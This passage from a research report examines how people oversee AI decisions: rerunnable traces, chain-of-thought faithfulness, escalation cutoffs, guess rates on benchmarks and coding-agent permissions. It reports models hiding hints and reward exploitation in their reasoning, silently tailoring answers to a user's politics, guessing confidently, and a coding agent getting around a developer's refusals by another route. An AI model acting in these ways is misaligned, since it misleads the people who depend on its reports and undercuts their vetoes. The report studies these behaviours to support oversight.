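False passes are the greater danger because nothing prompts the software to send them for review. It passed between 41% and 52% of the cases in which the experts had found a defect, depending on the images and the projects. The escalation rule would not have caught most of these errors. The researchers used agreement among five runs of the same model as a proxy for confidence. When they set aside every case with agreement below 0.8, between 43% and 80% of the remaining decisions were still wrong, depending on the model and the choice of images, as the models often made the same mistake in all five runs. Newer models have since replaced the versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 tested, so the error rates may now be lower.

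The software could also reach a correct result from the wrong finding. In one task, a drawing referred to a detail that did not exist. When given close-ups, the software correctly answered "does not meet" in 18 of 20 trials, but only 7 of the 20 outputs identified the bad reference.

### A trace that runs again without the model

Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2026), in *VADAOrchestra*, give the language model more freedom. Their system answers questions such as whether a bank has lent too much to one borrower. The model chooses which ready-made calculations to run and in what order, and it can write new rules when no existing rule fits. A separate logic engine does all the calculations. The trace lists every calculation and rule and is itself a program, so anyone with the same data can rerun it without the model and get the same result.

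In their example, an analyst at a central bank asks about the largest loans and credit lines of "Bank Gamma", which may not commit more than 25% of its capital to one borrower. The figures imply capital of 80 million, so the limit is 20 million. The bank has committed 13.1 million to DeepLogic and 11.5 million to NeuralLinker, both within the limit. A fixed procedure would probably stop there, but the model detects that the two companies have similar profiles and looks up who controls them. The same fund controls both, so the model writes a rule that adds up the commitments by controller. The engine then reports a total of 24.6 million, or 30.75% of capital, which exceeds the limit.

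The analyst can check each of these steps, including the rule that the model wrote, but the trace doesn't show her why the model investigated only these two companies. If the model had missed the similarity, the trace would have ended with two acceptable loans, and rerunning it would have produced the same wrong answer every time.

The new rules are another weak point, because the software checks only their syntax before running them. A rule that took the larger of the two commitments instead of their sum would pass this check and give 13.1 million on every run. An analyst who reads the rules could spot the error, but she would need to understand the rule language or have somebody translate it.

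### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

When a language model writes its own reasons, there is no record of rules to compare them with, so researchers give the model a reason for choosing an answer and check whether its text mentions that reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

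The researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. One hint was a remark from the user, "I think the answer is (X)", and another was code that seemed to reveal the grader's answer. If a model chose B without the hint and the hinted C with it, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. A chain of thought that argued for C purely from the subject matter would leave out the probable cause, as the parole system does when it cites revocations after using a home address.

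*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the chains of thought of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

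Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, almost twice its earlier rate.

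The method of scoring accounts for part of such differences. Young scored the same texts in two ways. In one, a single language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a search for telltale words came first, and three models judged the texts without any. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of text:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
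|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% | 69% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in data attached to the question | 70% | 60% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 78% | 81% |
| "Unauthorized access revealed this answer" | 79% | 88% |

The professor hint moves from second lowest to highest, plausibly because models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not state that they relied on him. The mention alone is useful to an operator, who learns from it that the model was given the professor's opinion. She would still not know that the answer would have been different without it.

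Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test in 2026 on thirty models with the original hint wordings and also could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. With a recent model as judge, DeepSeek-R1 seemed far more faithful than in the Anthropic study, while a judge from the period of that study gave a result close to the published one. In one disputed case, DeepSeek-R1 solved a question about contract law properly and then added that the attached answer key "confirms" its choice. One judge classified the answer as dependent on the key and the other did not. Nobody has correct answers to score the judges against, so the exact percentages in all these studies deserve little weight.

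A more robust finding is that all thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hints were wrong. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It shrank to 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, but every model still showed a gap. This is fairly good news for operators, who most need a warning when something has misled the model. The GPT-5.6 models, however, often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. But for the GPT, Gemini and newer Claude models, the companies release only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit a mention of the hint that the original contained.

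### What reaches the person reading the answer

Operators often see only the final answer and the short explanation that comes with it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
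| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of the cases. The most extreme example is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose chain of thought contained such words in 93% of 819 cases and whose answers never did. A word search is crude, since words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a longer text has more chances to contain them. That can't explain why the words never appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, but a very short answer might give no reasons at all, and then the omission would mislead nobody.

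The hints in these experiments were part of the question. Many systems now also fetch emails, notes and files, and Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Appear*. In one of their scenarios, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model also receives material that reveals the user's politics, either as a summary or as raw messages that it has to infer them from. This material is either in the user's own message or in the result of a search that the model seems to have made.

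Between 43% and 58% of the answers leaned towards the user's preference. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a search result than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw messages.

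These results are a concern for the operator of, say, a hiring assistant that has read a manager's emails. The operator may not know which emails it read, and their influence is least likely to appear in its stated reasons.

Asking for better reasons did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in unrecorded tailoring between search results and user messages then narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models left more of their tailoring to the user's message unrecorded. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

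### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

Stated reasons are faithful if they reflect what caused the answer, but an operator also needs to know whether they justify it. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for decisions under written rules, such as whether a contract permits something or whether a basketball trade complies with league rules.

In their example, two chains of thought both correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, but the claimant had a valid waiver. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the loss was not covered. Fok and Weld's warning applies to the first. An operator who knows about the waiver would see that the reason is wrong and might approve a claim she should have rejected.

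The researchers collected 86,784 responses from six open-weight models. One language model extracted the reasons stated in each response, and fixed code compared them with a reference. The code checked whether the response used the right rules, judged every required condition correctly, cited evidence for those judgments and combined the judgments properly. Three experts reviewed a sample and agreed with 87% of the automatic labels.

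On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The figure ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

Not all of these justifications were wrong. A response counts as incomplete if it omits a required ground, even if every step it states is correct. Suppose a claim must meet three conditions and plainly fails the first. Rejecting it on that basis alone is logically sound, but the benchmark marks the response as incomplete because it did not assess the other two. The 40.2% therefore includes some harmless shortcuts along with real errors such as the overlooked waiver. The average was still 35.7% without counting failures to combine the conditions properly.

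Instructions to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

Using another model to check the reasons did not work well either. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 automated evaluators correct decisions with complete and incomplete grounds. The best evaluator would score a complete justification above an incomplete one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model the researchers trained specially for the task reached 69%. One evaluator approved nearly everything, recognising 98% of the complete justifications but only 10% of the incomplete ones. The evaluators did not see the reference grounds, and neither does an operator who has only the model's account and the case file.

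### Right rules, wrong facts

If a fixed rule layer makes the decision, it can't skip a condition its rules require. The trace shows every required fact or that one is missing. But each fact still comes from a language model, and the rules come from people or, in VADAOrchestra, partly from the model.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured the two parts separately. Their system prepares training data for chatbots by labelling which of two replies to a request is better. A language model first records ten facts, such as whether the user asked for step-by-step instructions and whether the reply was a refusal. Eight handwritten rules then turn these facts into a verdict on each reply, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which reply is labelled better.

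The rule layer worked as its designers intended. They recomputed all 465 labels from the stored facts without the model. A program that checks logical consistency proved that no two rules could give the same reply different verdicts.

The facts the model recorded were less reliable. On 200 requests that six people had also classified, the model matched the most common human answer about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions 76% of the time. In all 43 of its errors on this point, the model recorded a request for steps that the people did not see. When two other language models classified the requests instead, one reversed 46 of the 465 labels and the other reversed 40.

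One such error can reverse a verdict. Suppose a student says she is studying for a biology exam and asks how a certain poison affects the body, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The rules classify this as an unjustified refusal, but if the model wrongly records that she asked for instructions, they classify it as justified. The error appears in the trace as an ordinary fact, and every later step follows correctly from it. A reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the recorded fact with her question, but not by only rerunning the rules, which would produce the same verdict. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether people find more mistakes when they have such records.

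The rules can also produce a wrong verdict from accurately recorded facts. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, a good reply might explain how to set up their own. The system would record a sensitive topic, a request for a method and a reply with useful information, and its rules would call this "harmful compliance", the worst verdict, because the record doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative. The consistency check can't detect this fault, because the rules don't contradict one another. Clancey long ago made the same objection to MYCIN, that a trace shows which rule fired but not whether the rule is sound.

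Contradictions between rules can reveal some bad ones. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes software that advises police officers on whether they may share someone's personal data. If no rule applies, it asks the officer for more information. If one rule permits the sharing and another prohibits it, it records the conflict for an expert to resolve. The designers expect most conflicts to come from a wrongly encoded rule or a missing exception, and some from the law itself.

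A single rule that misstates the law would cause no conflict, and the officer would receive a definite answer. But the software displays the legal source of each rule behind its answer, so an officer who doubts the answer can compare the rule with the article. MYCIN's users could not do this with the rule about tetracycline.

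## Language models that escalate or say they do not know

The software that checked construction documents sent a result to a reviewer whenever one of its confidence figures fell below 0.8. A cutoff like this determines how much work reaches people and how many errors get past them. An organisation that knows the costs of a review and of an error can calculate where to set the cutoff. The same calculation applies when a model answers "I don't know", because that also leaves a person to settle the case.

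### When a review is worth its cost

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive how likely software's prediction must be to be right before the software should act on it rather than pass the case to a person. One of their test tasks is predicting whether a hotel guest will keep a booking. Suppose that a wrong prediction costs the hotel $80, and that having a clerk phone the guest instead costs $20 in staff time. If the software has a 70% chance of being right, acting on its prediction costs an average of 0.30 × $80 = $24, so the call is cheaper. If it has an 80% chance, acting costs an average of $16, which is less than the cost of the call.

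In general, let p be the chance that the software is right. Acting costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average, and escalating costs one review. Escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

For the hotel, this gives 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The construction checker's cutoff of 0.8 would be appropriate if an error cost five times as much as a review.

The formula assumes that the person always gets the case right. Suppose the clerk reaches the wrong answer 10% of the time. Escalating then costs $20 for the call plus 0.10 × $80 for her mistakes, or $28. Acting costs less than that whenever the software has more than a 65% chance of being right, so the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. In general, the reviewer's error rate is subtracted from the threshold. On a yes-or-no question, software that picks the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so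 at these prices, consulting a reviewer who errs in 25% of cases or more saves no money.

The relevant error rate is the clerk's rate on the cases she receives. In the experiment where people guessed incomes from census facts, the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A clerk who errs on 10% of all bookings might err on 25% of those where the software has low confidence. Sending her too many cases may raise her error rate further.

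The software also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in this estimate shifts the cutoff by the same amount. If the hotel's software overestimates its chance by 10 percentage points, it will act on some predictions that have only a 65% chance of being right. Each of these costs an average of $28, while a reliable call would have cost $20.

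### Eight models with different cutoffs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The four main tasks used records of real decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first made a prediction, then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

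Most prompts included a clue about how accurate the prediction was likely to be. For example, one clue stated that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. By varying the strength of the clues, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. That accuracy is the model's own threshold, and the formula converts it into the cost ratio that would justify it:

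| Model | Threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

According to the line the researchers fitted to its choices, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. No cost ratio could justify that. These prompts didn't mention costs, so the other thresholds are neither right nor wrong in themselves. But if a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, its software would behave as if errors had become five times as expensive. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

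The thresholds are rough because they come from straight-line fits, and several models' escalation rates didn't follow a straight line. Overall, all eight models escalated less as the clues got stronger, but some escalated more at certain points. None of the eight is among the best models of late 2026, so the spread across them is more informative than any single figure.

The researchers removed the clues to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model then escalated as often as it had with clues indicating 90% accuracy, they inferred that its estimate was 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some comments.

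This measure is indirect, since no model stated a probability. A clue about accuracy may itself make a model escalate more by raising the possibility of error. If so, the model would look overconfident without the clue. Overconfidence also doesn't always lead to too few escalations. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied estimate of its own accuracy among the eight models, at 97%, yet it escalated most of its cases.

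The experiment treated past human decisions as the right answers. A model was therefore counted as right about a loan if it matched the lender's decision, even if the lender had turned away somebody who would have repaid. The person who receives an escalated case is also correct by definition, so the experiment can't show what happens when reviewers make mistakes. The hotel records are a little different because they show what guests did, which a clerk who read only the booking would also have had to guess.

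In a fifth task, the models judged which people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The six models that took part escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases, and the clues made little difference. Escalating this often seems sensible for a question with no agreed answer, although at least three of the six also escalated most cases in the other tasks.

### Teaching a model the rule

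DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to make two of the models escalate at a chosen threshold. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a review, as in the hotel example, and counted an escalation as correct if the model's accuracy given the clue was below 75%. Some prompts stated the costs, and some runs let the model reason for longer before answering.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
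|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| Longer reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

The low scores in the first row are expected, because the researchers scored those choices against costs that they hadn't told the models. The last two rows give a fairer comparison. Among models that reasoned at length, stating the costs added 17 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 14 for GPT-5-mini. Without much reasoning, the smaller Qwen model gained almost nothing from the same information.

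Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of one review. After this training, the model made the right choice nearly every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50. It did equally well on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

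When the researchers removed the clue, correct choices fell from 100% to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates the model's skill. If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% likely to be right. Any estimate near 80% then leads it to escalate, which is nearly always correct. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the right choice depends on an accurate estimate. There the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It had learned in training to apply the rule, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

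An organisation would therefore have to supply the clue, for instance by scoring past decisions on each type of case. This is possible for hotel bookings, where it soon becomes clear whether the guest arrived. It is much harder for parole, where the outcome is often unknown. Scoring past decisions also doesn't help with a new type of case, where a warning would be most useful.

### How often models guess

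A model asked a factual question has the same choice between acting and holding back, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models make that choice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which consists of hard questions with short, definite answers in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, and models can't search the web or use other tools.

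Another model sorts the answers into four groups. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* then defines what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This is the share of questions a model guesses at among those it doesn't answer correctly, so "guess rate" is a plainer name. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November 2026 rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at "max", its top effort setting. Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon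 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

The guess rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table uses the published scores to estimate what happens to 100 questions, and adds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the test. The last column is based on a cost of $80 for each wrong answer and $20 for reviewing each question left open or only partly answered.

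| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | $1,140 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | $1,730 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | $1,120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | $1,160 |

A buyer can't choose between these models on guess rate alone. At these prices, Claude Fable 5.2 costs about the same as the two Gemini models, although its guess rate is 5 times Carbon's and 14 times Argon's, because it answers so many more questions correctly that it has few left to guess at. If a wrong answer cost $800 instead, as it might in medicine, Argon would be by far the cheapest of the four, at about $2,700 compared with $9,800 for Fable. If it cost $40, Fable would be the cheapest.

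GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the table, but its accuracy was second only to Fable's, so it got between 65 and 79 questions in 100 right and between 12 and 21 wrong.

Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for different counts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later that day, 2%. Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%. The gap between OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis's is far too large to come from measurement error, so the two must have used different questions, different denominators or both.

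### Declining more without knowing more

A model can lower its guess rate without getting any better at recognising what it doesn't know. Suppose that a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. It could decline some at random, or it could decline mainly the ones that it would get wrong:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
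|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Declines half at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 40% |
| Declines 76 at random | 14 | 10 | 76 | 11% | 40% |
| Declines 35 it would get wrong and 5 it would get right | 55 | 5 | 40 | 11% | 8% |

The last two policies have the same guess rate, but only the last one depends on where the model is weak. Random refusals lower the guess rate because every question the model declines counts in the denominator, including those it could have answered. The uncertainty-admission rate over all questions is no better a guide, since it is highest for the model that declines 76 questions at random.

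*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses two measures to separate the two abilities. Precision is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, and recall is the share of would-be errors that it declines. The model that declines half the questions at random has a recall of 50% and a precision of 40%, which is its ordinary error rate. For the last model in the table, both are about 88%. To calculate either measure, testers have to make the model answer the questions it declined, which the Artificial Analysis test doesn't do.

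The last column of the table offers a partial check without that extra step. A model that declines at random would get the same share of its answers wrong as if it had answered every question. About 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers were wrong, so if it had declined at random, it would have got about 96% of all the questions right when made to answer, far more than the 79% that Claude Fable 5.2 got right. Argon must therefore have tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, though it may also have declined many that it could have answered.

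In other results from the same firm, a model's guess rate is only loosely related to how much it knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guess rate on Artificial Analysis' current list, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed at 4% of the questions it didn't get right at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a user who pays for more reasoning may also get more guesses. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

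Blanket caution can't easily explain that last change, because a model that declines at random also loses correct answers. OpenAI seems to have made its model better at choosing when to decline. But the rate rose in the next version, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the current questions.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such guesses to the two stages of a model's training.

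In the first stage, the model learns from a huge body of text which words are likely to follow which. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least 20% of the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. The first admits it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses at all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, despite giving 36 wrong answers. A developer who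 chooses between them by score will choose the one that guesses.

Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when p − k(1 − p) is greater than zero, or p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of three points raises this threshold to 75%, the same as for the hotel. The size of the penalty therefore indicates to a model how serious errors are, and a penalty of zero implies that they are harmless.

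Jackson and colleagues built a one-point penalty for each wrong answer into their test's overall score. They acknowledge that, oddly, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) says its broader ranking now scores models separately for accuracy and for not guessing, and gives accuracy twice as much weight.

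Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests will be enough while the main ones still reward guessing, and they want the main ones scored differently. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which trains models, and their argument about incentives is convincing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing comes from test scores. Human raters may be another source. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Changing how tests are scored would not remove that preference.

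Some also argue that certain errors are unavoidable, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model can still decline to answer when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues note that one that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. If so, developers can use this ability when they train a model to decline, which would fit the large differences between the models of autumn 2026.

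### What people do with admitted doubt

Many systems answer with a warning when they are unsure, rather than declining. The warning helps only if the reader responds differently to doubtful answers, and its wording can matter. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective.

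Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely a system should show its uncertainty. Their 192 participants, who had university degrees but did not work in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them wrong. Participants could open the links in the model's answers or search the web before they decided.

One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw each word shaded in red according to how unlikely the model had been to choose it.

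| Uncertainty shown | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading words in red as a warning made people follow the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% when no uncertainty was shown. They followed more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, and the experiment found no significant change in how well they told the two apart. One possible reason the warning increased reliance is that a model can be confident in its wording but wrong about the fact, in which case the false statement has hardly any red shading.

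Percentages for the whole answer or for each argument didn't significantly change how often people followed the model, and didn't lower their confidence in it. They did lower people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.3 on a five-point scale to 4.1 and 4.0. People who feel less sure of their own judgment aren't necessarily more willing to reject a wrong recommendation.

These results reflect the displays as well as the level of detail, because each level used its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own kind of picture. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is old by 2026. Villavicencio and colleagues did not adjust its uncertainty figures, and they note that such figures often show high confidence even when the answer is wrong, which can leave people without a warning. More accurate figures might have led to better decisions, as the statements of uncertainty did in Mercado's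 experiment with drones and boats.

The group that saw the arguments also checked less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as a shift from independent checking to relying on the model's own account of its uncertainty.

The searches suggest a more favorable interpretation, in which people who saw the arguments saved effort mostly on questions the model got right. They searched for only 16% of those questions, but for 34% of the ones it got wrong, which matches the overall rate in the group without uncertainty figures. Searching didn't guarantee a correct answer, however. One participant who reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident got half of the questions wrong.

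## Coding agents that ask permission and get interrupted

The hotel's software showed a clerk one booking at a time. A coding agent may take dozens of actions to carry out a single request, so its user has to choose which to check. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the most widely used coding agents. A developer types a request such as "fix the login page", and a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on her computer until it finishes, asks her a question or gets interrupted.

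She can supervise this work in several ways, which correspond only loosely to acceptance, veto and escalation:

| What happens | Closest term | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| She approves an action that the agent requests | Acceptance | She may not have read the request |
| She rejects the action | Veto | The agent may try another route to the same result |
| She turns on automatic approval | Acceptance in advance | She decides before she knows what the actions will be |
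| She interrupts the agent while it works | Veto | She may simply have what she needed |
| The agent stops to ask a question | Escalation by the software | The question may be about her preferences |

A coding agent may work around a user's refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. One developer described refusing several requests from an agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

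### What the usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

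Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
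| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 14% of interruptions were therefore not objections to the agent's work, and another 5% came from users changing their minds. Counting every interruption as a veto would overstate how often people thought the agent was wrong.

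### Two versions of the clarification finding

The study's best-known result about the agent's questions has two versions. In the body of the study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the summary, which Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code asked for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

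These are different claims. If the agent asked questions in 4% of turns on simple tasks and 10% on complex ones, while people interrupted 7% of turns on complex tasks, only the first claim would be true. The study's text gives no percentages for either comparison. The body states that the agent stopped more often than people interrupted it, but doesn't include the factor of two. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* later repeated the first claim and added that people interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

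Independent data suggest instead that users interrupt more often than agents ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers seem to have counted only questions asked through a special tool, which would miss questions the agent wrote as ordinary text. The volunteers may also work differently from other users.

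Anthropic considers the increase on complex tasks a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also involve more choices to ask about. The company acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The right rate of questions depends on how harmful errors and interruptions are, so a doubling could be too little or too much.

### Monitoring and its rivals

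Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to experienced users switching from approving each action to monitoring the work as a whole. This is plausible, because a user who must approve every action can stop the agent at the next request, while one who has turned off the requests has to interrupt.

However, the shift to automatic approval alone can't easily explain all the extra interruptions. As automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% of turns. If the rate under each method didn't depend on experience, and all sessions were equally long, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and only 1% under manual approval to produce that rise. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too.

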